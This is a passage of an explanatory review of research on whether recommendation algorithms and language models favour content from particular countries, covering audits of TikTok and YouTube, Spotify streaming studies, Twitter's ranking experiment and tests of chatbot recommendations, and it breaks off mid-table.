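Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months repeating the earlier audits. Published code was incomplete or unavailable, and TikTok's web pages changed several times during the project. The earlier studies had reported that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but in January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time mattered more.

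The cause could be a change in TikTok's algorithm, in its videos or in the method. In one earlier audit, for instance, the test accounts sometimes watched videos that matched their assigned interests for less time than other videos. The missing likes and follows could also have made watching look more important than it is. The team could not separate these causes because it did not have the videos recorded in the original studies.

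Chance differences between accounts had also grown. Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts with identical behaviour at the same time and compared the hashtags on their videos. The average overlap was only 10%, compared with 35% in an earlier study. When identical users see such different feeds, researchers need many accounts to detect a difference between countries. The 232 trials at each site in Kyrgyzstan therefore guard against chance differences far better than the three TikTok accounts for each age and country. However, Saffari and Pierri found that their three accounts gave similar results in the search part of the audit.

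Location had a strong effect on TikTok's recommendations, but the size of the effect depended on how similarity was measured. By a strict measure based on shared hashtags, recommendations to accounts that appeared to be in different countries were about a tenth as similar as recommendations to different accounts in the US. By a looser measure, which counts two videos as similar if they share one hashtag or part of one, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80% to 90% within the US.

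An audit therefore describes one platform at one time. The Kyrgyz study took its search terms from May 2023 and was published in 2026, so YouTube may already treat some of them differently. Repeating the test would show whether a skew persists, and keeping the recorded videos would help explain any change.

### Where researchers have looked

In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman and colleagues reviewed 176 audits of online platforms published up to the end of 2024. Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies dominate these audits, as they do research on human behaviour.

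| Country studied | Audits | Language studied | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | English | 132 |
| Germany | 24 | German | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | Russian | 9 |
| France | 8 | French | 7 |
| Russia | 7 | Chinese, Spanish and Italian | 5 each |

Another 44 audits covered a mixture of countries, and 17 covered a mixture of unspecified languages. None focused on Hindi, which has over 600 million speakers, and only one focused on Amharic. Five included Brazil and one included Indonesia. Urman and colleagues searched only for publications in English, but trial searches in six other languages found no more audits.

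Where the researchers work partly explains this imbalance. Researchers at American institutions contributed to 96 of the audits. However, researchers at Swiss institutions contributed to 15, none of which focused on Switzerland, and none of the seven audits of Russia had an author based there. Lack of access doesn't explain the imbalance, since online platforms can be reached from almost anywhere.

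An audit that tests an American platform with only American accounts cannot detect a home-country effect. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) makes the related point that findings from one country or language generally cannot be extended to others. A lack of published evidence that YouTube serves Hindi speakers badly may mean only that nobody has checked.

Audits also cover a narrow range of platforms and questions. Sixty-seven examined Google's search engine and 31 examined YouTube, while five examined TikTok and three examined Spotify. Urman and colleagues sorted the problems that audits examined into nine types, including harmful content, price discrimination and the quality of information. The nine types do not include favouring one country's films, music or videos over another's.

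## Evidence from real users and platforms' own experiments

Test accounts can show what a platform offers, but not what people play, skip or look for on their own. Records of real users can show whether listeners and viewers in different countries are converging on one culture, though they rarely show whether a ranking system is responsible. A few studies come closer to establishing cause by comparing songs people chose with songs a service recommended, or by switching off ranking for a random group of users.

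### Dominance, adaptation and demand

A 2020 joint report by the culture ministries of France and Quebec argued that whether people discover a French-language work depends increasingly on the global strategies of a few large companies, which their recommendation algorithms can put into effect. *Recommandations algorithmiques et découverte des contenus francophones sur les plateformes de streaming* (Jamet, Lumeau and colleagues, 2025) quotes the report. A traditional record shop stocked about 10,000 albums, while streaming services offer more than 50 million recordings. The ministries are therefore concerned that global platforms may be unable or unwilling to show French songs to people who aren't looking for them, even though the songs are available.

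Lesota and colleagues describe a broader version of this view, in which cultural exchange mostly benefits a few dominant Western cultures, especially American culture, and threatens to overwhelm the others.

The sociologist Roland Robertson used the word "glocalization" for the way countries take up global forms and adapt them to local tastes. On this view, a revival of local music continues globalisation instead of reversing it. *The Sound of Diversity* (Cuntz, Muscarnera and Sahli, 2025) gives the example of hip-hop in German, French and Italian, which has built loyal audiences at home. Someone who fears American dominance could reply that the form is still American. Statistics on artists' nationality cannot settle that disagreement, because they count an Italian rapper as Italian whichever view is right.

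Platforms tend to argue that their rankings follow demand, as Netflix did when it defended pooled data with the example of anime fans. Spotify researchers make a related assumption in *Local Trends in Global Music Streaming* (Way, Garcia-Gathright and Cramer, 2020), where they interpret changes in what people stream as changes in what they prefer. They acknowledge that this treats the music itself as fixed, although its quality and its relevance to other countries may also have changed.

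If American platforms are drawing everyone towards American culture, the share of local content should fall as streaming spreads. If the adaptation view is right, that share should hold steady or grow. The demand view is compatible with either trend, so testing it requires comparing what people choose with what the system recommends.

### Five and a half years of Spotify streams

Way and colleagues analysed all Spotify streams of at least 30 seconds from January 2014 to October 2019, over three trillion after exclusions, to measure how strongly people preferred music from their own country. Economists call this preference home bias. "Home" here means the listener's country, not the platform's.

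They used a gravity model, which economists developed to predict trade. It assumes that two countries trade more if they are large and less if they are far apart. In simplified form, the version for music is:

log(streams of country *i*'s music in country *j*) = constant + *a* × log(size of *i*) + *b* × log(size of *j*) + *c* × log(distance) + *d* × (1 if *i* and *j* are the same country) + *e* × (1 if they share an official language)

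The number *d* measures home bias. The researchers also let *c*, *d* and *e* change over time. The table shows their estimates for 51 countries, converted from logarithms.

| Effect on streams, other things being equal | Early 2014 | Late 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Music from the listener's own country | 14 times as many | 19 times as many |
| Shared official language | 5 times as many | 7 times as many |
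| Twice the distance | 29% fewer | 33% fewer |

Listeners thus became more attached to music from their own country, in their own language and from nearby. This reversed the fall in home bias that an earlier study of paid downloads had found.

Home bias on Spotify could have risen without anyone's taste changing, because people who joined late tended to play more local music and less American music than early users in the same country. Way and colleagues therefore left out countries where Spotify had launched after 2013 and repeated the analysis for the people who joined in each year from 2014 to 2017. Home bias rose within each group, so new users do not explain the whole increase.

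These results count against the idea that streaming was steadily replacing local music with foreign music. They are weaker evidence about American music in particular, because the model gives each exporting country its own term at each date, and this term absorbs most of any general rise in the popularity of American songs abroad. Local and American music could both have gained at the expense of songs from other countries. Way and colleagues did find that the US share of all streams in 2019 was not far from what the size of its population and economy would suggest, which fits the market-size explanation.

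The labels may also exaggerate home bias slightly. When no other source gave an artist's country, the researchers used the country where the artist ranked highest. A singer of unknown origin whose fans live mostly in Peru would be labeled Peruvian, so those fans' listening would count as local. The effect is probably small, since artists without a recorded country tend to be obscure.

### Charts that drifted apart

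Music charts provide a second test. Bello and Garcia's *Cultural Divergence in popular music* (2021) compared Spotify's daily top 200 songs in 39 countries from January 2017 to June 2020. It measured variety as the number of different songs divided by the total number of chart places, so this measure falls when the same hits appear in many countries.

Variety in the charts rose from 2017 and levelled off around the end of 2019. The songs began to sound less alike, and chart places became more evenly spread among them. Variety also rose in charts from iTunes, Apple's download shop, and kept rising there into 2020.

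Most songs reach the charts of only one or two countries, so an overall measure like variety reveals little about worldwide hits. Bello and Garcia therefore borrowed zeta diversity from ecology, where it measures the number of species that several sites have in common. Here it is the average number of songs shared by groups of two to twenty countries. This number fell for groups of every size, and fastest for the large groups, which means that global hits had become rarer.

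Two countries' charts could drift apart because they import music from different places, so a growing difference does not necessarily mean that either chart is more local. The pattern on Spotify was partly regional. Western countries formed one cluster, and Asian countries and Brazil formed another. Spain grouped with Latin America rather than its European neighbours. Countries within a cluster grew more alike while the clusters grew apart. So listeners were not all moving towards American music, but some may have been moving towards music from a larger neighbour or in a shared language, as with Russian videos in Kyrgyzstan.

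Bello and Garcia doubt that changing tastes caused the divergence, because a population's tastes usually shift slowly, as one generation replaces another. They suspect changes in production instead. Record companies are bad at predicting hits, and cheaper recording lets many more artists try. Some artists whom companies would once have rejected become popular, often mainly in their own countries.

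They also think their data rule out one form of the adaptation view, in which the big record companies tailor pop to each market. The average label had 5.88 songs in the charts in early 2017 and about one fewer in early 2020, while the number of labels grew. This is weaker evidence against Robertson's idea, which doesn't require large companies to do the adapting, so an independent Italian label that releases Italian rap fits it just as well.

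Spotify's users may also differ from other listeners. *Social Links vs. Language Barriers* (2024) notes that Spotify is not a major music service in South Korea, where its users may choose it for its Western pop. Spotify's Korean chart would then understate how much Korean music people there listen to. Bello and Garcia suspected something similar in Turkey and Brazil, whose charts resembled each other mainly because both contained many American songs. They thought the cause could be either internationally minded early users or a small local catalogue.

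### More recent trends

Later figures are more mixed. Cuntz and colleagues, economists at the UN's intellectual property agency, examined iTunes charts in 17 countries from 2013 to 2022. The share of local songs rose in Japan, Italy, Germany and South Africa, and fell in the United Kingdom, Brazil, Spain, Belgium, Australia and Mexico. In France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, an earlier rise had slowly begun to reverse.

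This doesn't directly contradict the Spotify study, which ended in 2019 and covered all streams. People who still bought downloads in 2022 were a shrinking and probably unusual group. But the results mean the return to local music can't be called a worldwide trend.

Large countries may also have benefited more than small ones. Page and Dalla Riva, in *Big European countries are the winners in the latest music ‘glocalisation’ trends*, updated their earlier research on how local artists dominate streaming charts. Page is a former chief economist of Spotify, and Dalla Riva works for Audiomack, another streaming service. If their headline finding holds, a large home audience helps local artists compete with foreign ones, and local artists' success in Germany or Italy is weak evidence about smaller markets.

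The newest figures for video cover what companies produce. *Explaining local originals* (Rijo, 2026) cites the research firm Ampere Analysis, which found that 52% of the seasons of original series that Netflix released in 2025 were not in English, up from 49% the year before. Non-English seasons were the majority for the first time, and 21% of new seasons were in Spanish.

These figures do not give the local share in any country, because a Spanish-language series, for example, is not local content in Poland. Laws also affect what services offer and fund. EU rules require at least 30% of a streaming catalogue to be European, and France requires services to spend at least a fifth of their French revenue on French and other European productions. Companies also do not invest everywhere. Amazon stopped commissioning original series in Africa and the Middle East in January 2024 and moved the money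 to Europe. None of this shows how Netflix or Amazon ranks the finished series.

### Why more local listening doesn't clear the ranking system

Local listening can rise even while a recommender holds it back, if people choose most of their music themselves. Bello and Garcia cite Spotify research that attributes up to a fifth of streams to the algorithm.

| Local share | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
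| Songs people choose | 40% | 55% |
| Songs the service recommends | 35% | 45% |
| All listening | 39% | 53% |

Local music's share of all listening has grown by 14 percentage points, but the gap between what people choose and what the service recommends has widened from 5 points to 10. Anyone who looked only at the last row would conclude that the system was becoming friendlier to local music.

It would also be a mistake to rule out a platform as the cause of the rise. Bello and Garcia point out that Spotify announced more personalised playlists in March 2019, which could have made listening in different countries diverge if the system used listeners' nationality. This change cannot be the whole explanation, because divergence had started two years earlier and also appeared on iTunes. But both companies were expanding their catalogues and using more recommendations, and hits on one service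 can spread to the other.

Editors' choices can be powerful too. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, estimated how much being on a Spotify playlist increases a song's streams. For large playlists curated by Spotify's staff, they measured the sudden change in a song's daily streams when staff added or removed it. For the automatic Global Top 50, they compared songs that just made the list with songs that just missed it, since these should otherwise be similar.

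Being on *Today's Top Hits*, a playlist with 18.5 million followers, added almost 20 million streams to a song, nearly a quarter of the average total for songs on the playlist. Being on the Global Top 50 added about 3 million. Ranking first on the US edition of *New Music Friday*, a weekly selection of new releases, added about 14 million.

Most of the benefit from Spotify's global playlists went to American songs from major labels. Spotify also publishes a separate *New Music Friday* for each country, and these lists contained more domestic music. Aguiar and Waldfogel show that local listening in a country depends partly on what Spotify promotes there, but they did not test whether either selection was biased. Editors may have picked the songs that listeners in each place were most likely to enjoy.

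### Chosen and recommended songs in France

*A geographical bias in a music streaming market* (Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues, 2024) compared paid streaming with downloads in France over 36 weeks of 2017, using downloads as a rough measure of what people sought out and paid for. An earlier version of the study, *An American bias in a local music streaming market?* (Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues, 2023), broke the market down by the artist's country.

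| | French | US | UK | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All songs outside the top 1%, downloads | 41.3% | 24.5% | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| All songs outside the top 1%, streaming | 42.3% | 27.0% | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| Songs over ten years old, downloads | 30.8% | 29.7% | 20.5% | 19.0% |
| Songs over ten years old, streaming | 27.6% | 38.7% | 15.8% | 17.9% |

Among the most popular 1% of songs, French artists had at least half of both downloads and streams, while American artists had 12% of downloads and 16% of streams. Studies based on charts therefore miss much of the American presence. *Au-delà des tops !* (Lumeau and Moreau, 2024), a study for the French culture ministry, also reports that the French share falls and the American share grows as songs get less popular.

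Lumeau and colleagues conclude that, outside the charts, streaming favours American music at the expense of French music. The raw shares support this only for older songs. For all songs outside the top 1%, the French share was slightly higher on streaming than in downloads, and the British share was lower. When the researchers compared the same songs on both kinds of service, they found that, relative to a French song, an American song over ten years old had a 34% higher market share on streaming than in downloads.

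That figure does not isolate the effect of recommendations. Someone who bought an old Bob Dylan album in 2007 and still plays it every week adds nothing to download sales in 2017, but on a streaming service, every play counts. If old American songs get more repeat plays than old French ones, streaming will raise the American share even without a recommender.

The researchers therefore turned to a second set of records, which covered about 15 million streams by 5,500 French subscribers to a European music service over six months of 2019. The service had recorded how each stream began:

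| Origin of the stream | Share of streams |
|---|---|
| The user's own search | 48.1% |
| A playlist the user had made | 28.3% |
| An algorithmic recommendation | 19.2% |
| A playlist by a streaming platform or record company | 4.4% |

For each song, Lumeau and colleagues compared the streams the service "pushed" with those users started themselves. Relative to French songs, American songs, especially old ones, did better in algorithmic recommendations than in users' own choices. This suggests that American songs were not popular only because French listeners wanted them. Playlists by platforms and record companies did not favour American songs more than users' own choices did.

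This is the best evidence here against the claim that rankings simply follow demand, because it compares the songs recommended on one live service with the songs users chose there. It conflicts with *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, in which public models trained on Deezer's data recommended more local music than French users had played. However, the Deezer study used a different baseline and did not test the company's own system.

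People's own choices are still an imperfect measure of demand. French radio stations must play a quota of French music, and listeners may search by name for songs they heard there. They may use recommendations for less familiar music or for background music at a party. The difference between what they choose and what the service recommends would then partly reflect what they use recommendations for. The bias could also be larger than it looks, because users' own playlists may contain American songs that the service once recommended.

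The service was European, so the preference for American songs did not favour music from the company's home region. Lumeau and colleagues suggest that songs from a large country are more likely to suit a large audience, so algorithms select them. This would be an effect of market size, not of the company's home country.

Two earlier studies that Lumeau and colleagues describe also give little support to the idea that platforms simply benefit American music. After a rights dispute removed music from YouTube in Germany for several months, George and Peukert compared music sales there with those in Austria, where tastes are similar. They concluded that YouTube helped both local and American music. Aguiar and co-authors compared Spotify charts with overall music sales in 17 countries in 2014 and 2015. Local music did worse on Spotify than in overall sales, but the gain went to music from small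 countries rather than American music. Both studies measured the effect of a whole service, including its catalogue and users, and looked only at the biggest hits.

### Twitter's unranked feed

Randomly switching off personalised ranking for some users gives the clearest evidence of what it does. Twitter did this for years. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports on a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that saw posts in reverse chronological order. Because Twitter assigned accounts at random, the control group should have been similar to the group with personalised ranking in taste, nationality and politics.

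The researchers, several of whom worked for Twitter, studied posts by elected legislators in seven countries. They measured amplification by comparing the share of users the posts reached in the group with ranked feeds and the group with unranked feeds. If a party's posts reach 2% of users with an unranked feed and 3% of those with a ranked feed, ranking has amplified them by 50%.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. Differences between the users in the two groups cannot explain this, so ranking itself changed which politicians people saw. That conclusion is much firmer than any drawn from consumption records. But seven countries is a small sample for a general rule. If the direction in each country were a coin toss, ranking would favour the right in at least six of them about one time in sixteen.

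The experiment is weaker evidence about whether Twitter exported American assumptions. The same ranking formula could have spread a pattern that its engineers had accepted at home. Or right-wing politicians in most of these countries may write posts that attract more replies and shares, which would produce a similar result wherever the company was based. The exception shows that an effect found in six countries may not appear in a seventh, so a platform cannot assume that a test result from one market holds elsewhere.

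The study also compared parties within countries. It did not test whether ranking favoured American posts over local ones, although comparing the same two groups could have shown this. Suppose local posts make up 60% of an unranked feed and 50% of a ranked one in B, but 80% of both in A. Ranking would then be reducing the share of local content in B but not in A.

The algorithm can influence even an unranked feed. Twitter may have suggested some of the accounts that people in the control group followed. The people they followed also mostly used the ranked feed, which affected what they reposted. Both problems would probably make the measured effect of ranking too small. The results also come from a system that the company has since changed many times.

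### YouTube videos that people regretted

The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit linked to the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to use a browser extension to report YouTube videos they wished they hadn't watched. According to Mozilla's *News Byte*, 37,380 people in 190 countries installed the extension, and 1,662 people in 91 countries filed 3,362 reports. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos.

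Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* found that the rate of regretted videos was 60% higher in countries where English is not the main language, and particularly high in Brazil, Germany and France. It also found that regretted videos about the pandemic were especially common in languages other than English.

Mozilla links this to YouTube's safety policies. YouTube had said that its changes cut the time people in the United States spent watching recommended borderline content by 70% on average. Its statements suggested that it had introduced the changes in English-speaking countries first. If so, the safeguards would show a home-country effect, which would fit the harmful results that test searches returned in Amharic.

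The project's weak point is its reliance on volunteers, who chose to install a program designed to find fault with YouTube. Only about 4% of them reported anything, so a small difference between countries in how often volunteers report could produce the whole gap. Suppose every volunteer in two countries sees one video they regret. If 5% report it in the first country and 8% in the second, the second has a 60% higher rate even though YouTube's recommendations were equally bad in both. News coverage of the project, distrust of American technology companies or different ideas of what is regrettable could all cause such a difference.

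Dividing countries by language also doesn't show why their rates differ. YouTube may have weaker filters in languages other than English, or people may upload more harmful videos in those languages. Brazil, Germany and France are large markets with widely spoken languages, so a shortage of data alone seems unlikely to explain their high rates. Mozilla's figures justify running a controlled comparison, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how much worse YouTube is outside the English-speaking world.

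### TikTok's American retraining

In January 2026, TikTok moved its US business into a joint venture with majority American ownership. *Algorithm Under Control* quotes the new company's promise to "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on data from American users. Retraining could provide a valuable natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor while others stay the same. It would change the data while keeping much of the system's original design, which came from a Chinese company.

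As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of how the retraining has changed what Americans see. AFP's *TikTok in the US goes American, but questions remain* (2026) said at the time of the deal that it was unclear whether the app's 200 million American users would notice any difference.

It is also uncertain how much of the system has changed ownership. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* explains that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept nearly 20% of the new company and the intellectual property behind the algorithm. The American firm Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it on its own or block ByteDance's updates. In a May letter to the new company, Senator Markey's office (2026) raised concerns about the safety of such updates.

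To measure the effect of the retraining, researchers would need recordings of American feeds from before and after it, and recordings from the same period of feeds in a country that kept the old system. Without the second country for comparison, they could mistake a new trend or a change in the app's data collection for an effect of the new training data.

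## Tests of language models that give recommendations

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It can suggest films to someone in country B without viewing records from any country. It could still favour country A's films, either because people have written more about them or because its developers tuned it towards answers that suited users in A. Companies in several countries now build such models, so researchers can ask models from different countries the same question.

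### Two ways into recommendation

The more visible way language models give recommendations is by answering direct requests, such as when someone asks a chatbot for a film or a pair of running shoes. The model answers from what it has learned, sometimes after a web search. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up about 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

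A language model can also work inside a platform's own recommender, where users never see its text. The professional network LinkedIn described such a system, Profile Relevance, on November 9, 2026. According to *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026), the system summarises each member's profile and posting history, and uses a language model to turn members and posts into vectors. It then looks for posts by people the member doesn't follow, matching on topic, location, job title, industry and other factors. The business blog Makhana Mornings, in *LinkedIn’s AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026), adds that a post qualifies only after someone outside the author's network has liked, shared or commented on it.

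PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* reports that LinkedIn replaced several sources of candidate posts with a unified system, and that the company considers closeness in meaning a better guide than collaborative filtering or regional trends alone. The difference is clearest for new members who have entered only a headline and a job title.

For these members, the model's associations with a job title matter a great deal. In France or Germany, a notary is a highly trained lawyer who handles property sales and wills, while in most of the United States a notary mainly witnesses signatures. If a model's training text mostly uses the American sense, a new member in Lyon who writes "notary" could get posts about earning extra money by witnessing loan documents. Including the member's location should reduce such errors. This example is hypothetical,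 and only tests on LinkedIn's own system could show how often such errors occur.

### Where a default comes from

When a user doesn't mention a country, the model's answer depends on its training. Much of the training text comes from the web. *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models* (Kruspe, 2025) notes that about 46% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is in English. Russian is second, with 6%.

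A model can exaggerate an imbalance in its training text. Suppose 55% of the people who recommend a thriller online name film X from country A, and 45% name film Y from country B. A model that always gives the most likely answer will recommend X every time. Chatbots usually add some randomness, which reduces the effect.

Familiar names have a similar advantage. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested three American models on lists of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, with one real brand and nine invented ones. A model with no preference would have recommended each about 10% of the time, but none of the three ever recommended an invented brand, in English or in Chinese. A model trained on little text about a small studio in B may treat its films much like the invented brands, even though the studio is real.

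Developers then tune the model, typically with example answers and people's ratings of its replies. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traced 14 models' geopolitical favouritism towards particular countries to this stage. The favouritism also varied with the language of the question. The tuned version of a small model from the French company Mistral scored −1.46 on favouring France when asked in English and +0.45 when asked in French. All four Chinese models became less favourable to China when asked in French.

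If the default comes from the web pages used in training, a company in B that trained on the same pages would get much the same default, but if it comes from tuning, a team in B with different raters might get a different one. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that American English had an advantage in the data for both stages, so the two can reinforce each other. However, that study concerns varieties of English and the geopolitical study concerns opinions about countries, so neither shows which stage determines a list of films.

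### Five hundred films and a user with no background

The cold-start study by Andre and colleagues measured a default directly by including a neutral user with no stated attribute. In its film test, Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, picked 20 films in each of five runs from a list of the English titles of 500 of IMDb's highest-rated films. The study counted a film as Western if it came mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand.

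| Description of the user | Western share of recommended films |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| "an American" | 94.0% |
| "a German" | 91.3% |
| "a British" | 89.3% |
| "a Buddhist" | 93.3% |
| "a Muslim" | 85.3% |
| "an African" | 96.0% |
| "a Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "an Asian" | 45.3% |
| "a Japanese" | 22.0% |

Andre and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards Western content, particularly when it has no information about the user. That conclusion depends on what share of the 500 films was Western, which they don't report. The next table shows how many percentage points each result would differ from a random selection for three possible catalogues.

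| Western share of the 500 films | No description | "a Chinese" | "a Japanese" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +21 | −22 | −48 |
| 80% | +11 | −32 | −58 |
| 90% | +1 | −42 | −68 |

If nine tenths of the catalogue was Western, the model added almost nothing to the Western share for the user with no description. The results only rule out a catalogue that was more than 97% Western, because the lists for "a Japanese" contained about 16 non-Western films out of 20 and the catalogue had at least that many. Andre and colleagues released the list of films, so anyone could count the Western ones.

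The catalogue could also explain the figure for "an African", which they call anomalous and tentatively attribute to the training data. If the 500 films included hardly any African ones, the model had almost none to recommend. They also write that lists for non-Western users still leaned heavily towards Western films compared with an unbiased distribution. Measured against the catalogue, that would be true for "a Chinese" only if less than 48% of the 500 films were Western, which seems unlikely for IMDb's favourites.

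Five lists of 20 films contain 100 films in total, so every share should be a whole percentage. The published shares all fit a total of 150 instead, which suggests that the test differed slightly from the description.

The neutral user's list was about as Western as the American's and the German's. This could mean that the model assumed a Western user, or that it chose the most celebrated titles for anyone whose description gave it no strong reason to do otherwise. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' film preferences lean towards critically acclaimed titles. The paper used a canon of acclaimed films that itself leans towards Western Europe and North America.

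### Correcting a default or applying a stereotype

Telling the model that a user is Japanese cut the Western share of its recommendations from 91.3% to 22.0%. This might correct a bad default or replace one crude guess with another, since a Japanese fan of French cinema would get better recommendations without mentioning their nationality.

The shares for "a Chinese" and "an Asian" are nearly the same, so the model may have treated Chinese users as generic Asians and offered them Japanese and Korean films. A count of Western and non-Western films can't show whether it did. The study also didn't measure what Chinese or Japanese viewers choose, so its results aren't enough to call 48.0% or 22.0% a correction.

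Gemma 3 models rely on gender stereotypes when they are given little other information about a user. The smaller Gemma 3 4B filled 35.0% of the list with action films for a user with no description, 40.5% for "a boy" and 14.8% for "a girl". When Andre and colleagues told the 12B model that the user was a fan of action films, most descriptions, including "girl", changed its lists less than they had without that information, so the stated taste partly displaced the stereotype. On a real service, a guess about nationality should likewise affect recommendations most in a user's first few sessions.

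Bigger models in the study were not consistently less sensitive to such descriptions. In music and films, the 12B version's recommendations changed more than the 4B version's, perhaps because it followed the description more closely. All the models tested came from American companies, and newer ones have since replaced them. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what a leading chatbot would recommend in late 2026.

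### American and French models on music

Kruspe asked two models to name the top 100 bands, singers, solo musicians, instrumentalists and composers, and to give each performer's country. ChatGPT-4 represented the United States, and Mixtral-8x7B, made by Mistral, represented France. Performers from Western countries, especially the US, dominated both models' lists, which included almost no Asian or African performers.

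"Top 100" could mean the most famous musicians in the world, in which case a list full of Americans may be fairly accurate. Kruspe therefore also asked the models to rate every country's music on six qualities, including creativity, complexity and tradition. Western countries again did best on almost all of them, except tradition, where India, for example, was rated highly. These ratings are harder to defend as a report of who is famous, but nobody receives recommendations as ratings of countries.

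Mixtral's answers were slightly more varied, mainly because it included more African musicians. In the top-100 lists, the extra musicians came more from English-speaking countries than from French-speaking ones, which would not be expected if the difference came from France's ties with its former colonies. French-speaking Africa gained mainly in the ratings for tradition. Mixtral is a French model but favours American music, which is evidence against a simple preference for the builder's own country. However, testing two Western models can't establish whether a model from Asia would differ, and both models are long out of date.

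### American and Chinese models on brands and cities

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, and two American ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In March 2025, they asked each model 207 questions on each of ten topics, in English and from Sweden. The questions imitated nine types of consumer, such as people on a budget and people interested in health. The researchers then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer.

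The table shows how many American entries the models recommended for each European or Asian one, averaged across consumer types and converted from logarithms. A figure below 1 means American entries were in the minority.

| Topic and comparison | Gemini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend cities, US to Europe | 47 | 5.5 | 0.37 |
| Weekend cities, US to Asia | 47 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Hotel chains, US to Asia | 13 | 11 | 6.4 |
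| Electric cars, US to Asia | 4.3 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Running shoes, US to Asia | 6.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| Universities, US to Asia | 42 | 143 | 140 |
| Smartphones, US to Asia | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Gemini's most frequent weekend destination was Asheville, a small city in North Carolina, and GPT-4o's was Portland. Neither makes sense for a weekend trip from Sweden. Both models may not have received the user's location, but in that case they appear to have defaulted to an American user. DeepSeek most often suggested Paris.

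Rienecker and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek has a smaller American tilt than the two American models they tested. It had the smallest tilt of the three in nine of the 16 comparisons in their results, compared with about five expected by chance. But it recommended Tesla in 88.9% of its answers about electric cars, almost as often as the American models did, although China's BYD sells more electric cars than any other company. It also favoured American running shoes and universities over Asian ones about as strongly as the American models did, or more strongly.

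The researchers grouped all of Asia together, so they could have missed a preference for Chinese entries in particular. They also dropped any entry that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. If ten Asian universities had each appeared in 4% of answers, none would have been counted, though together they would have filled 40 places per 100 answers. The ratios of about 140 to 1 probably mean that no Asian university reached this threshold, so the exact size of the ratios means little.

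The questions may have biased the answers too. GPT-4o wrote them, and an American model could easily have written questions that suited American shoppers, which would push all three models' answers in the same direction. The differences between models are also hard to attribute to their countries, because the two American models differ greatly from each other. For weekend cities compared with Europe, Gemini's ratio was almost nine times GPT-4o's.

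*Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (Huang, Situ and Ye, 2026) found a larger contrast between three American and three Chinese models that were asked about workplace software in English. The table shows how often the models mentioned the brand in question.

| Brand's origin | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 31.2% | 96.8% |
| Global or mixed | 71.6% | 88.6% |

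Chinese models mentioned every kind of brand more often, but their lead was 66 points for Chinese brands and only 9 for Western ones. This gap is consistent with a home-country effect, but there are good reasons to doubt the figures. Many questions already named the brand, as in "What is Slack?", so a mention is not necessarily a recommendation. The researchers work for the company behind one of the brands, which is also their main case study. They also give November and December 2026 as the test dates, although the paper appeared in January of that year.

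The overall rates are also odd, which is another reason to treat the test as weak evidence until someone repeats it. Huang and colleagues removed about a third of their data because the questions contained Chinese characters, and they say most of those questions were about Chinese brands. Yet the overall rates, 58.3% and 88.9%, are exactly the simple averages of the three rows above, as if each group still had the same number of questions.

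### Chinese models with American answers

Researchers have tested more language models with surveys of values than on the recommendations they give. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models' answers to two established questionnaires with those of thousands of people in both countries. All twenty models gave answers closer to those of the American respondents. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

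Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found a similar default in most of the eight models they tested, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Mistral Large and two DeepSeek models. Naming a culture moved seven of the eight closer to it, but the models had trouble matching Japan and China. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also found that DeepSeek's models leaned towards the US, and concluded that the bias does not come only from where a company builds its model.

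These results suggest that shared training text, rather than the builder's country, is the main explanation. Chinese developers may also have used American models' answers in training, which would carry American tuning into a Chinese product. But a model's survey answers about family or authority don't determine which films it suggests.

The country where a model is built does seem to affect which questions it answers well. In *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese models generally did better than American ones on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry. A Chinese model could therefore be better at naming suitable Chinese books when asked, but still recommend American ones by default.

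### The language of the question

The most recent tests concern shopping. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) used ChatGPT's website in August 2026 to ask for recommendations of accounting software for freelancers. The test varied the language of the question and the location of the internet connection independently, with six runs for each combination. The table shows how many runs named the most frequently recommended local supplier.

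| Connection | Asked in English | Asked in the country's main language |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Oslo | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Istanbul | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tallinn | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

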